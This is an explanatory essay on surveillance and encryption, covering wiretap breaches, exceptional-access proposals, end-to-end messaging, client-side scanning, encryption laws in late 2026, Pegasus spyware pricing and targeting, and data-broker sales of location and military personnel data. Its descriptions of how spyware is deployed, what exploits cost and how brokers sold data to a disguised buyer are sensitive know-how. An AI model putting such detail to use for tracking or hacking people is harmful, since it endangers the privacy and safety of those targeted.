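Intruders also breached the FBI's own systems. On 17 February 2026 the Bureau noticed unusual activity on a network that, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), held the results of court-approved surveillance, such as records of the numbers that suspects' phones had contacted. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026) could not at first confirm a link to wiretapping. By April, Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) cited a notice to Congress that the network contained surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. A wiretap creates sensitive records at the phone company and at the agency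 that ordered it, and intruders have now reached both.

### Keys under doormats

In 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, Diffie, Schneier and Susan Landau, made the general case against exceptional access in *Keys Under Doormats*. Diffie and Landau had already warned in *Communications Surveillance* that wiretapping becomes riskier as its technology becomes more sophisticated.

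*Keys Under Doormats* makes three main technical objections. Exceptional access conflicts with forward secrecy, because somebody has to keep a way of recovering old messages. It also makes systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws, especially when secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them. Finally, it creates a store of keys or credentials valuable enough that hostile intelligence services will try to steal it. The paper also raises the problem of which governments would get access. A company that builds a mechanism for the FBI will find it hard to justify refusing it to the police in China or Russia.

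Supporters of access can accept much of this and still argue that the risk is manageable. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a design for locked phones. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key, and the manufacturer would keep the private key in a vault. Police who had the phone and a warrant would make the phone display the encrypted passcode, then send it to the manufacturer to decrypt. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently stop it from working normally, so nobody could use the method to spy on its owner secretly.

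Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already guard secrets of this kind. Apple has a key that proves to every iPhone that a software update is genuine, and a thief who obtained it could do enormous damage. His critics replied that a few trusted employees use such a key occasionally, whereas the vault would have to handle requests from thousands of police forces. Each request would be an opportunity for fraud. The cryptographer Eran Tromer described how criminals could plant a fake phone that displayed the encrypted passcode of somebody else's phone. The police would obtain the decrypted passcode and type it into the fake phone, which would transmit it to the criminals.

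Careful engineering might prevent that particular trick. Ozzie's design also has an advantage that the critics tended to overlook, which is that watching each person still takes separate effort. A spy who stole the private key would still have to get hold of each phone, so the theft would not allow mass surveillance from a distance. Anyone who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could have decrypted calls recorded anywhere on the network. Ozzie's design offers much less protection where the police seize a great many phones, as they did from protesters in Hong Kong, and the government can make the manufacturer cooperate.

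Later in 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, proposed instead that a messaging company add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant without notifying the others. The messages would stay end-to-end encrypted, but the police would be able to read them as one of the recipients. Levy and Robinson argued that this needed no master key or weaker cipher, and that it was no more intrusive than the crocodile clips investigators once used to tap telephone lines.

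Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and dozens of others rejected the idea in an open letter in 2019. People who use encrypted messaging rely on the app to tell them whose keys can open their messages, and the proposal requires the app to deceive them. The company would also have to build this capability into everybody's copy of the app, even if it used it against only a few suspects.

The comparison with crocodile clips also leaves out the fact that an officer had to attach them to each line. A company could add a hidden participant to another conversation with a single instruction, from the same sort of central location that CALEA gave the phone companies. Only the law and the company's own controls would limit the number of conversations monitored. An intruder who gained the necessary access could give the same instruction, which is roughly what happened in Athens.

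## End-to-end encrypted messaging and the police case against it

Levy and Robinson proposed adding a hidden participant to conversations because an ordinary wiretap doesn't work against end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages use the protocol that Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin designed for the app now called Signal.

### Keys that the carrier never holds

The protocol lets two phones establish shared keys through a server without revealing the keys to it, even if the phones are never online at the same time.

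1. When Bob installs the app, his phone makes several pairs of keys. It keeps the private keys and sends the public ones to the server. One pair identifies Bob for as long as he keeps the app, and most of the others serve for one new conversation each.
2. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone fetches a set of his public keys and combines them with its own private keys, using Diffie and Hellman's method several times over. Bob's phone later does the matching calculation and gets the same secret. The server has seen only public keys, which are not enough to compute it.
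3. Both phones turn the secret into a chain key, *C₁*. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, turns *C₁* into a key for the first message, *K₁*, and the next chain key, *C₂*. The phones then delete the old keys. Somebody who steals *C₂* cannot work back to *K₁*.
4. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the replying phone sends a new public key, and both phones mix a new shared secret into the chain. A thief who copied the keys on Monday loses the conversation once this has happened, unless the thief can still get into a phone.

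A dishonest company could give Alice its own public key in place of Bob's, read her messages and pass them on to Bob. Alice and Bob can detect this by comparing a "safety number" that their phones compute from both identity keys, but few people do. WhatsApp has kept a public log of keys since 2023 so that software can make a similar check.

The server still needs the delivery address for each message, and its operator can see the time, the approximate size and the internet addresses of the phones. Since 2018 Signal has put the sender's name inside the encrypted part of most messages. An operator who recorded addresses and times could often work out the sender anyway, so this protection depends partly on Signal's policy of not keeping such records.

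### What a legal order produces

Companies with similar encryption hold very different records. The table is based on a January 2021 FBI guide that the transparency group Property of the People obtained.

| | Signal | WhatsApp | Apple's iMessage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Dates of registration and last connection | Basic subscriber records | Basic subscriber records |
| Contacts | None | The target's address book, and users who have the target in theirs | 25 days of lookups |
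| Live record of who messages whom | None | Sender and recipient of each message, every 15 minutes | None |
| Content | None | None from WhatsApp, but an iCloud backup may contain it | Readable if the user backs up to iCloud |

A lookup happens when a phone checks whether a number can receive iMessages, so it does not prove that anybody sent one. WhatsApp and Apple have since let users encrypt their backups end to end, but neither made this the default. Even a careful person's messages may therefore be readable in a friend's backup.

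Metadata recorded as messages are sent can be enough to identify a journalist's source. In 2018 American investigators suspected Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official, of giving confidential bank reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist. Metadata from an encrypted app showed the two exchanging about 70 messages in some 20 minutes, shortly after midnight. Investigators then searched her phone and found messages on it. Edwards received a six-month prison sentence.

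### Encryption by default

Apple has encrypted iMessage end to end since its launch in 2011. WhatsApp finished rolling out end-to-end encryption in April 2016, when it had about a billion users, and by 2025 it had more than three billion. Its owner, Meta, began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. Most of these people received encryption through a software update without choosing it, so protecting one more person cost almost nothing.

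Companies can withdraw encryption just as easily. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups, to new users in Britain after a secret government order. In March 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would drop its optional encrypted chats after 8 May, saying that very few people used them.

### The police case

In April 2024, 32 European police chiefs issued a joint declaration against the spread of end-to-end encryption on social platforms. They feared that companies would no longer be able to hand over a suspect's data under a lawful order or search their own platforms for illegal material. The first is targeted surveillance and the second is mass surveillance, although the police usually argue for them together.

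The argument about suspects starts from a rule that most democracies accept, that the police may read private letters or listen to calls only after persuading a judge that they have good reason. With end-to-end encryption, a judge can still issue the order, but the messaging company cannot provide readable messages. This matters most when the messages are themselves the crime, as when an adult grooms a child, or when they are the only evidence of who planned a crime. Default encryption also protects criminals who would never have taken precautions, many of whom the police would otherwise catch because they are careless.

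Companies' own searches matter because abused children are often too young or too frightened to go to the police. An investigation may begin only because software recognised a photograph. American companies report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police forces around the world. Once a company encrypts its users' messages end to end, it can no longer search them on its servers.

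The police also object that a company made the decision. Meta put more than a billion people's conversations beyond the reach of warrants without a vote in any legislature, and neither voters nor courts can easily reverse it. This is an accurate account of how encryption spread, although Congress itself wrote CALEA's exemption for calls that a phone company cannot decrypt. Privacy advocates have the same reason to worry about corporate decisions, because Instagram's users had no vote on losing their encryption.

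### What the figures can settle

The American courts' annual wiretap reports count how often investigators met encryption and how often it defeated them.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Could not be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 220 | 192 |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 |

Investigators could not get past encryption in about 14 percent of the wiretaps authorised in 2019, up from well under 1 percent four years earlier. This probably understates the problem, because detectives who know that a suspect uses Signal have little reason to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a wiretap, and a tap they never request does not appear in the statistics. The fall to 1,735 wiretaps in 2025 fits that explanation, though it could have other causes.

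For months, FBI leaders said that encryption had kept the Bureau out of 7,775 phones in one year. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the Bureau had counted many phones more than once, and that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad made the best-known reply to the police case in a 2011 paper, *"Going Dark" Versus a "Golden Age for Surveillance"*. They pointed out that investigators had gained information about where people go and whom they contact, as well as the detailed records that companies keep on them. They thought any agency would prefer the powers it had in 2011, even with some encryption, to those of 1990, when wiretaps were readable.

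The figures since then mostly support Swire and Ahmad. Google alone received over twice as many geofence warrants in 2020 as American courts authorised wiretaps in 2015. But the police are not choosing between the powers they had in 1990 and those they have today, and plenty of one kind of evidence does not always make up for a lack of another. Location records led the police to Chatrie, but they would reveal very little about an adult who grooms a child from home. Swire and Ahmad are right about police powers as a whole, but the police have a good case about crimes that consist of messages.

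If Swire and Ahmad are right, their argument also counts against the claim that cryptography moves power away from the state. Encryption has made message content much more expensive to obtain, but metadata and location records have kept other kinds of surveillance cheap.

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports of child abuse in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of grouping related reports. Counted by incident, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, which is still a drop of seven million, or 19 percent. Messenger's encryption took effect that year and probably caused much of the drop. Investigators probably lost fewer useful leads than that, because many reports concern the same widely shared images or turn out not to involve a crime. Germany's federal police judged only about half of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 to be criminally relevant.

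Europe then lost reports for a reason unrelated to encryption. The law that let companies search unencrypted messages for abuse lapsed on 3 April 2026. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had "grave concerns" about this, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The EPP Group, the largest party in the European Parliament, put the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. That would be 20 million a year, about as many as NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024, so it is almost certainly too high for Europe alone. The group also claims that up to 99 percent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches, which would explain why the police care so much about those searches.

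### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning would restore some of these searches by moving them to the user's phone, where software checks a picture before encryption or after decryption. The software usually compares the picture with a list of known abuse images.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of a picture, designed to stay nearly the same after small changes, unlike an ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel is altered. To compute one, software shrinks the picture, removes the colour and records the broad pattern of light and dark as a string of binary digits. PDQ, a method Meta published in 2019, produces 256 digits, and Meta suggests treating two pictures as a match if no more than 31 digits differ. Resizing a photograph usually changes only a few digits. Child protection groups maintain lists of hashes from images they have verified, so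 a company can search for those images without possessing them.

Apple announced the most detailed design for scanning on users' devices in August 2021. An iPhone would have compared photographs being uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple could have decrypted the matches only after an account had about 30. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and produced two unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

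The marginal cost of collection is close to zero because a phone can hash a picture in a fraction of a second, and the person under surveillance pays for the phone and the electricity. Review can still be expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service carries ten billion pictures a day and wrongly flags one in a million. Twenty-one people working eight-hour days could check the 10,000 false alarms at a minute each. Software that looks for pictures nobody has catalogued makes more mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the service would need about 21,000 reviewers.

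*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by 14 security researchers including Diffie, Blaze, Landau and Schneier, argues that client-side scanning is bulk interception distributed across everybody's devices. The encryption stays intact, but the search covers people who are not suspected of anything. Users cannot inspect the list of hashes the scanner looks for, and the same software would detect a banned political cartoon if a government had its hash added. Offenders can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, while an attacker could send an innocent person a harmless-looking picture that triggers it.

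Levy and Robinson replied in a 2022 paper that engineers could deal with many of these risks. For example, a system might use only hashes that child protection groups in several countries had all approved, so that no single government could add one. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a news report from the privacy group anoni.net, notes that companies already match known images and cites the view of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child protection organisation, that the technique is effective and preserves privacy. Defenders can fairly add that nobody looks at a picture that does not match, whereas an officer on a wiretap hears much innocent conversation.

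Independent groups would make it much harder to add a hash secretly, but they could not stop a legislature from widening the search openly. At least nine EU governments already want companies to be able to search for new images and grooming as well as known pictures. Detecting grooming requires software that analyses conversations, so the assurances about matching known pictures do not cover it.

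### The law in December 2026

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order in January, covering end-to-end encrypted backups worldwide. Apple withdrew this protection in Britain rather than build a way in, which left new British users' backups more exposed to hackers as well as to the police. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users' data. The act forbids companies to reveal an order without permission, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether one is in force.

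The French Senate had added an article, 16 bis, to a cybersecurity bill to stop the state from making encryption providers build in weaknesses such as master keys. On 10 November 2026 the National Assembly voted 69 to 37 to delete it, according to MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026). The government had argued that the article threatened national security and conflicted with lawful interception. The interior minister said that deleting it would not authorise backdoors, and the deletion does not create a power to demand them. A joint committee of the two chambers could still restore the article.

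Canada's Bill C-22, which the House of Commons passed on 18 June 2026, would let the government require providers to build surveillance capabilities. Much like CALEA, it would require a provider to decrypt only if the provider had supplied the encryption and could undo it. It also prohibits orders that would create a "systemic vulnerability", a flaw exposing all users. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that an exception for people already under a warrant could allow a targeted capability that weakens encryption for everyone, MacSouverain reports. Critics of the hidden participant made the same objection. In mid-November the bill was before a Senate committee and technology companies were still seeking changes, according to MobileSyrup's *Tech orgs push back on Canadian bill that weakens encryption* (2026).

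**The European Union.** A temporary law again allows companies to search messages voluntarily. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 23 July 2026, and it runs until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover messages that a phone has not yet encrypted, so the derogation does not extend to client-side scanning. Parliament added this exclusion, but CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council did not regard it as binding for the permanent law.

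The European Commission proposed that permanent law in May 2022, and negotiators have still not agreed on it. By June 2026 they had provisionally settled that the law would cover encrypted services but not require them to decrypt messages or create access to them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a note to national ambassadors. A document leaked on 1 December put part of this in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

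Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific users, which would make it targeted surveillance. The IWF urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, which the former MEP Patrick Breyer publicised in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The negotiators had set a deadline of 8 December.

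The STOP CSAM Act, part of a proposed amendment to the US Senate's annual defence bill, would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services. The House version does not include it, and as of 5 December the two chambers had not published a joint text. Under the wording its sponsor released in June, a company could be liable for "recklessly" hosting abuse material, which usually means that it knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), also from anoni.net, explains that a victim could claim actual damages or a fixed $300,000, with no time limit for suing.

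The bill would not let a court find a company liable solely because it used end-to-end encryption or could not decrypt messages, but a victim's lawyers could still use those facts as evidence of motive or intent. A company could also defend itself by proving that it could not remove the material without compromising encryption, but only after somebody had sued it. More than 100 organisations working against child exploitation and trafficking want Congress to keep the measure, arguing that lawsuits would compensate survivors and make complicit companies change their behaviour. *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) sets out EFF's opposition. EFF mainly fears that small services would weaken their encryption to avoid the expense of a trial they might win. If so, companies would again be deciding who gets encryption, this time based on their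 potential legal costs.

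## Pegasus and the price of breaking into one phone

Spyware lets governments get round end-to-end encryption without help from Apple or WhatsApp. It copies messages from the phones of chosen targets, whereas client-side scanning would check pictures on everybody's phone. The best-documented spyware is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to police forces and intelligence agencies. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, and the case revealed prices, target numbers and training manuals that NSO had kept secret.

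### Entering a phone number

Spyware works on the device itself, where messages are unencrypted, so the strength of the cipher makes no difference. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) uses NSO's internal documents to describe how customers use the spyware. An operator enters a phone number, and the system checks the type of phone and the country it is in against the customer's licence. If the operator approves, the system tries to install the spyware, in many cases without the owner touching anything. The operator can then browse messages, photos and contacts, switch on the microphone or camera, and collect saved passwords, which may give access to the owner's online accounts even after the spyware is gone. For targets who are very careful or have no smartphone, NSO's training material suggested infecting the phones of people close to them.

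Pegasus customers need little skill. According to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a former employee of NSO's American affiliate testified that customers only had to enter a number and press "Install". NSO found the flaws and ran the servers that delivered the spyware, although it maintains that only its customers operate the system.

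### What one target costs

In 2016 the New York Times published figures from one of NSO's commercial proposals, which Security Affairs quotes. NSO charged $500,000 for setup and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones. Additional targets cost $15,000 each in a batch of ten and $8,000 each in a batch of a hundred. Yearly maintenance cost 17 percent of the total price.

An NSO executive later testified that European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million between 2018 and 2020 to hack 15 devices at a time, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million for using WhatsApp*. Hacking phones abroad cost another $1 million or $2 million. Because the licence limited how many phones could be hacked at once, a customer could drop one target and add another. If $7 million bought one year of access and each target was watched for 47 days, the average length of an American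 wiretap in 2025, the licence would cover about 116 people.

Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus in 2017 for 25 million zlotys, according to the European Parliament. Smalley's *Former Polish official indicted over spyware purchase* puts the price at $6.9 million. The justice minister later disclosed that the security services had used Pegasus against 578 people by 2022.

| Basis | Price | People | Cost per person |
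|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 proposal, setup and first ten iPhones | $1.15 million | 10 | $115,000 |
| 2016 proposal, a hundred more phones | $800,000 | 100 | $8,000 |
| Standard European licence, 47 days per person | $7 million | about 116 | about $60,000 |
| Poland, 2017 to 2022 | $6.9 million | 578 | about $12,000 |

The Polish figure is probably too low. The Independent reports that three agencies used Pegasus, but the price covers only one agency's purchase. If Poland also paid 17 percent maintenance for five years, the cost comes to about $22,000 a person.

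PRISM cost roughly $22 for each person whose messages it collected from American companies, assuming most of those people were not themselves targets. At the price Poland paid, Pegasus cost more than 500 times as much per person. Neither figure includes analysts' time. Using Pegasus on all of Poland's roughly 37 million people would have cost about $440 billion at that price, so getting around encryption this way is too expensive for watching a whole population.

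An ordinary American wiretap costs about $93,000, including only about $4,400 in phone company fees. If the police paid $12,000 for spyware instead of those fees, the total would rise by 8 percent. At $60,000, it would rise by 60 percent. Encryption therefore multiplies the cost of collection, but it raises the total cost of surveillance by a much smaller proportion when the police already consider a suspect worth weeks of officers' time.

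### Why governments do not hack everybody

NSO's charges, like Sprint's $30 for a month of phone locations, are prices, not the cost of providing the surveillance. A method that gets into one phone will usually work on many others of the same kind, so infecting one more may cost NSO very little. Its licences limit how many people a customer can target and in which countries, which keeps down the number of phones infected.

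The risk of discovery is a more durable restraint. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) points out that the more machines attack code reaches, the more likely someone is to notice and analyze it. The phone's maker can then fix the flaw for everyone, and the attacker has to find or buy another.

Replacements have become expensive. Bellovin and colleagues found that in 2012 and 2013 sellers asked between $20 and $250,000 for flaws and the code to exploit them. Zerodium, a company that bought flaws to resell to governments, offered $1 million for a way into iPhones in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. In 2024 another buyer, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million. The comparison is loose because these are offers, not completed sales, and the later ones were for methods that needed no action from the phone's owner. Still, phone makers have clearly made their products harder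 to break into, partly by isolating apps so that an attacker needs several flaws that work together.

Suppose a method costs $7 million and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it (the odds are invented). It would last about 1,000 uses on average, or $7,000 a phone. Hacking a million phones would use up about 1,000 such methods and cost $7 billion. The imaginary agency that bought one flaw and then paid only $10 a phone could do so only until someone noticed.

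### Journalists, activists and an election campaign

One document from the WhatsApp case lists 1,223 people whom NSO's customers targeted through a flaw in the app. CTech's *Inside NSO’s WhatsApp hack* counts 423 of them in Mexico, 100 in India, 82 in Bahrain and 69 in Morocco. About 100 of the targets in the case were journalists or human rights activists. The list is far from complete, since an NSO executive admitted that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020.

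In June 2022 NSO's chief lawyer, Chaim Gelfand, told a European Parliament inquiry that fewer than 50 customers targeted 12,000 to 13,000 people a year, according to Meister, in *Staatstrojaner Pegasus wird alle 40 Minuten eingesetzt*. Gelfand also dismissed as implausibly long a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that journalists believed NSO's customers had selected. At the rate he gave, customers would reach that number in about four years. This removes one of NSO's reasons for rejecting the list, though it doesn't show that the list is genuine. A number on the list also doesn't necessarily mean that the phone was infected, because operators enter numbers before they know whether an attack will work.

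In Poland the targets included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. State television, then loyal to the government, published private messages from his phone. A commission of the Polish Senate concluded that the use of Pegasus against opposition figures had made the election unfair. Notes from Poland's *Almost 600 people targeted with Pegasus spyware under former Polish government* (2024) reports that the minister responsible for the security services accepted that some targets, such as terrorism suspects, were legitimate. Leaders of the former ruling party insist that all the targets were legitimate.

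The 578 targets were about one Pole in 65,000. The high price of breaking into each phone protects everyone else well enough, but a government that wants to stay in power may need to read the messages of only a few dozen people. Encryption can therefore greatly reduce the number of people a government spies on without making the spying much less useful politically.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

In December 2024 a federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled that NSO had broken federal and state computer-crime laws, and its contract with WhatsApp, by sending its code through WhatsApp's servers (EPIC, *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*). In May 2025 a jury awarded Meta and WhatsApp $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton reduced the punitive damages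 that October and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

NSO now owes about $4.4 million in damages. It took in $61.7 million from hacking through WhatsApp between 2018 and mid-2020, and CTech reports an estimated profit of at least $21 million, so the damages alone would not have made the hacking unprofitable. The order to stop could cost NSO more if WhatsApp can enforce it.

That has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that an investigator had linked 23 new accounts to the company. WhatsApp withheld details of how the investigator had found them, because spyware makers could use the information to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). NSO's appeal against the judgment was still in progress in August (MLex,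 2026, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*). On 30 September a court dismissed a separate lawsuit by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, who plan to appeal.

### Hacking with a warrant

Gelfand told the European Parliament that the only alternatives to tools like Pegasus were mass surveillance and backdoors in everyone's devices. The computer security researchers Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau had made a more careful version of this argument in *Lawful Hacking*, when the FBI wanted a law like CALEA for internet services.

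The researchers started from the fact that complex software always contains mistakes, some of which let an attacker in. These flaws exist whatever Congress does, whereas a mandated access mechanism would add a new one to every user's software. The police would have to hack some suspects even with a mandate, because spies and major drug gangs can use foreign or home-made software that doesn't comply with American rules. The choice is therefore between hacking alone and hacking plus a mandate, and the researchers thought a mandate added too little to justify the danger.

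Under their proposal, the police would need a court's permission, and possibly separate orders for breaking in and for listening. The police software would collect only what the court had allowed and run only on the suspect's machine. The police would have to report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they found or bought it. They could keep using the flaw for a while, because makers take time to write a fix and users take time to install it.

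The reporting rule responds to the most serious objection, that police who keep a flaw secret leave everyone else exposed to it. In 2017, for example, the large-scale WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by using a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret until somebody stole and published its tool. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

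The rule would be hard to apply to the market that has since developed. Most police forces can't find phone flaws themselves, so they buy from companies like NSO, whose income depends on keeping flaws secret. If a customer had to report a flaw, it would lose its value to the seller's other customers, so the seller would either refuse the sale or charge enough to cover the loss. Bellovin and colleagues also expected police hacking to be rare and police demand to be too small to distort the market. Pegasus has thousands of targets a year, so that expectation looks too optimistic, although many of NSO's customers are intelligence agencies rather than police.

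Critics also fear abuse, and the Polish cases justify that fear. Courts had authorised the surveillance in every case the new government had investigated by April 2024, but prosecutors were examining whether officials had obtained the orders improperly and whether the judges knew which tool the agencies would use. A warrant requirement gives little protection if officials can mislead the judge. But this objection applies at least as strongly to mandated access, because a government willing to mislead judges could then have watched many more than 578 people for the same money.

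### Sixty thousand phones at once

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and criminals were among its main customers. French and Dutch police began collecting its users' messages on 1 April 2020. The company discovered the intrusion on 13 June and told its users to throw their phones away. According to Europol figures reported by The Hacker News (2023), police obtained more than 115 million conversations from at least 60,000 users, made 6,558 arrests, and seized or froze almost €900 million.

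EncroChat supplied its 60,000 users with the handsets, the software and the servers, so French investigators could use its servers to put their own software on the phones instead of breaking into each one separately. The cost of the operation is not public. If it was €30 million, an invented figure that is probably too high, it came to €500 a user, a small fraction of what Poland paid per target for Pegasus.

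The police did not need to break into phones on ANOM, an encrypted phone service, because the FBI secretly ran it with Australian police and received a copy of every message. When the police announced the operation in June 2021, more than 12,000 devices were in use and police had arrested over 800 people.

Both operations were mass surveillance of a service's users. Reviewing their conversations was unusually worthwhile because so many of the users were criminals. Reviewing the same number of conversations on an ordinary messaging app would lead to far fewer arrests.

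WhatsApp and Signal users also depend on one supplier for their software. If that supplier sent everybody a malicious update, it could do what the French police did to EncroChat. The high price of hacking phones one at a time therefore protects people only while the supplier remains honest and keeps intruders out.

### Cheaper flaws and faster repairs

Part of the price of a flaw pays for the time skilled people spend looking for it, and AI can do some of that work. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and 18 that were already there. The average cost was about $152 a task. Breaking into a phone takes several flaws in much better defended software, so this figure can't be used to estimate its price, but AI models have improved considerably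 since then. In 2026 they also found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though spyware that reads a phone's screen works without them.

Defenders can run the same searches. The contest required the systems to repair flaws as well as find them, and they fixed 43 of the planted ones. Phone makers have an advantage because they have their own source code and can look for flaws before releasing the software.

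AI's effect on the cost of hacking a phone depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose AI cuts the price of a method from $7 million to $1 million, but faster detection and repair limit it to 100 phones instead of 1,000. The cost per phone would rise from $7,000 to $10,000. If the method still worked on 1,000 phones, the cost per phone would fall to $1,000.

Security fixes protect only the phones that receive them. Bellovin and colleagues noted that an old, publicly known flaw may be enough to get into a device that its owner has not updated. A cheap phone that no longer gets updates could therefore become much easier to hack, even as new phones become harder to hack.

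## Advertising data, data brokers and government purchases

Poland paid at least $12,000 for each person it watched with Pegasus. A data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers, charges about 20 cents for a named person's address, income and religion. Nobody has to break into a phone to get this information, because other companies already hold it in readable form.

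Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this trade, because the company that receives the data can decrypt it. Once a weather app sends a user's location to its developer, the developer can store, analyse or sell it. Web encryption probably even gave some firms an advantage over others, because internet providers can no longer see which pages their customers read, while the websites and the advertising networks on those pages still can.

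### From a weather app to a border agency

Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, describes how a phone's location reaches the American government.

1. Somebody lets a weather app read the phone's position. The developer may have included a broker's code in the app in return for payment, in which case the position goes straight to the broker.
2. The position can also leave through an advertisement. When the app has space for one, an automated auction takes place within milliseconds. Many potential buyers receive a bid request, which may contain the phone's coordinates, its internet address and its advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps.
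3. The winner displays an advertisement. The losers have received the same bid request and can keep the data.
4. An aggregator such as Gravy Analytics buys records from many suppliers. Records with the same advertising ID form a history of one phone's movements.
5. Venntel, a Gravy subsidiary, sells the data to government customers. Another company, Babel Street, offers a search tool called Locate X. Its user draws a shape on a map, sees which phones were inside it at a given time, and follows any of them backwards or forwards for weeks.

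US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has bought phone location data from both Venntel and Babel Street. Encrypting every connection the data passes through would not protect the phone's owner, because each company along the way is meant to receive the data.

In a 2024 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said Gravy and Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. That averages about 17 signals a day per device, compared with 720 for Google's Location History, according to the Supreme Court. A broker's data on many phones is therefore patchy.

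Location data can identify a phone's owner, since the place where the phone spends every night is usually the owner's home. Sellers still often call the data anonymous because it carries an advertising ID instead of a name. Resch cites a 2013 study in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million people. The FTC described a Catholic priest who had to resign after a group bought location data and used it to track priests.

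### Twenty cents a name

In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) tested how easily a foreign government could buy information about American soldiers. The Duke University team searched 533 brokers' websites for the words "military" and "veteran", contacted 12 brokers, and bought data from three. It first approached brokers without posing as a foreign buyer, then used a .asia web domain and a Singaporean IP address.

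| Apparent location of buyer | What the data included | Records | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Contact details of active-duty personnel | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| United States | Contact details of friends and family | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| United States | Contact details and health conditions | 15,000 | about $0.22 |
| United States | Home addresses and mobile numbers | 5,000 | $0.125 |
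| United States | Net worth, credit rating, religion and politics | 4,951 | $0.213 |
| Singapore | Home addresses and mobile numbers | 5,000 | $0.32 |
| Singapore | Home value and interest in gambling | 5,000 | $0.12 |
| Singapore | Net worth, religion and children's ages | 5,048 | $0.25 |

The team paid roughly $10,400 for about 50,000 records. Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. Another said it would have to verify the team's identity unless the team paid by wire transfer. The team paid by wire and received the data.

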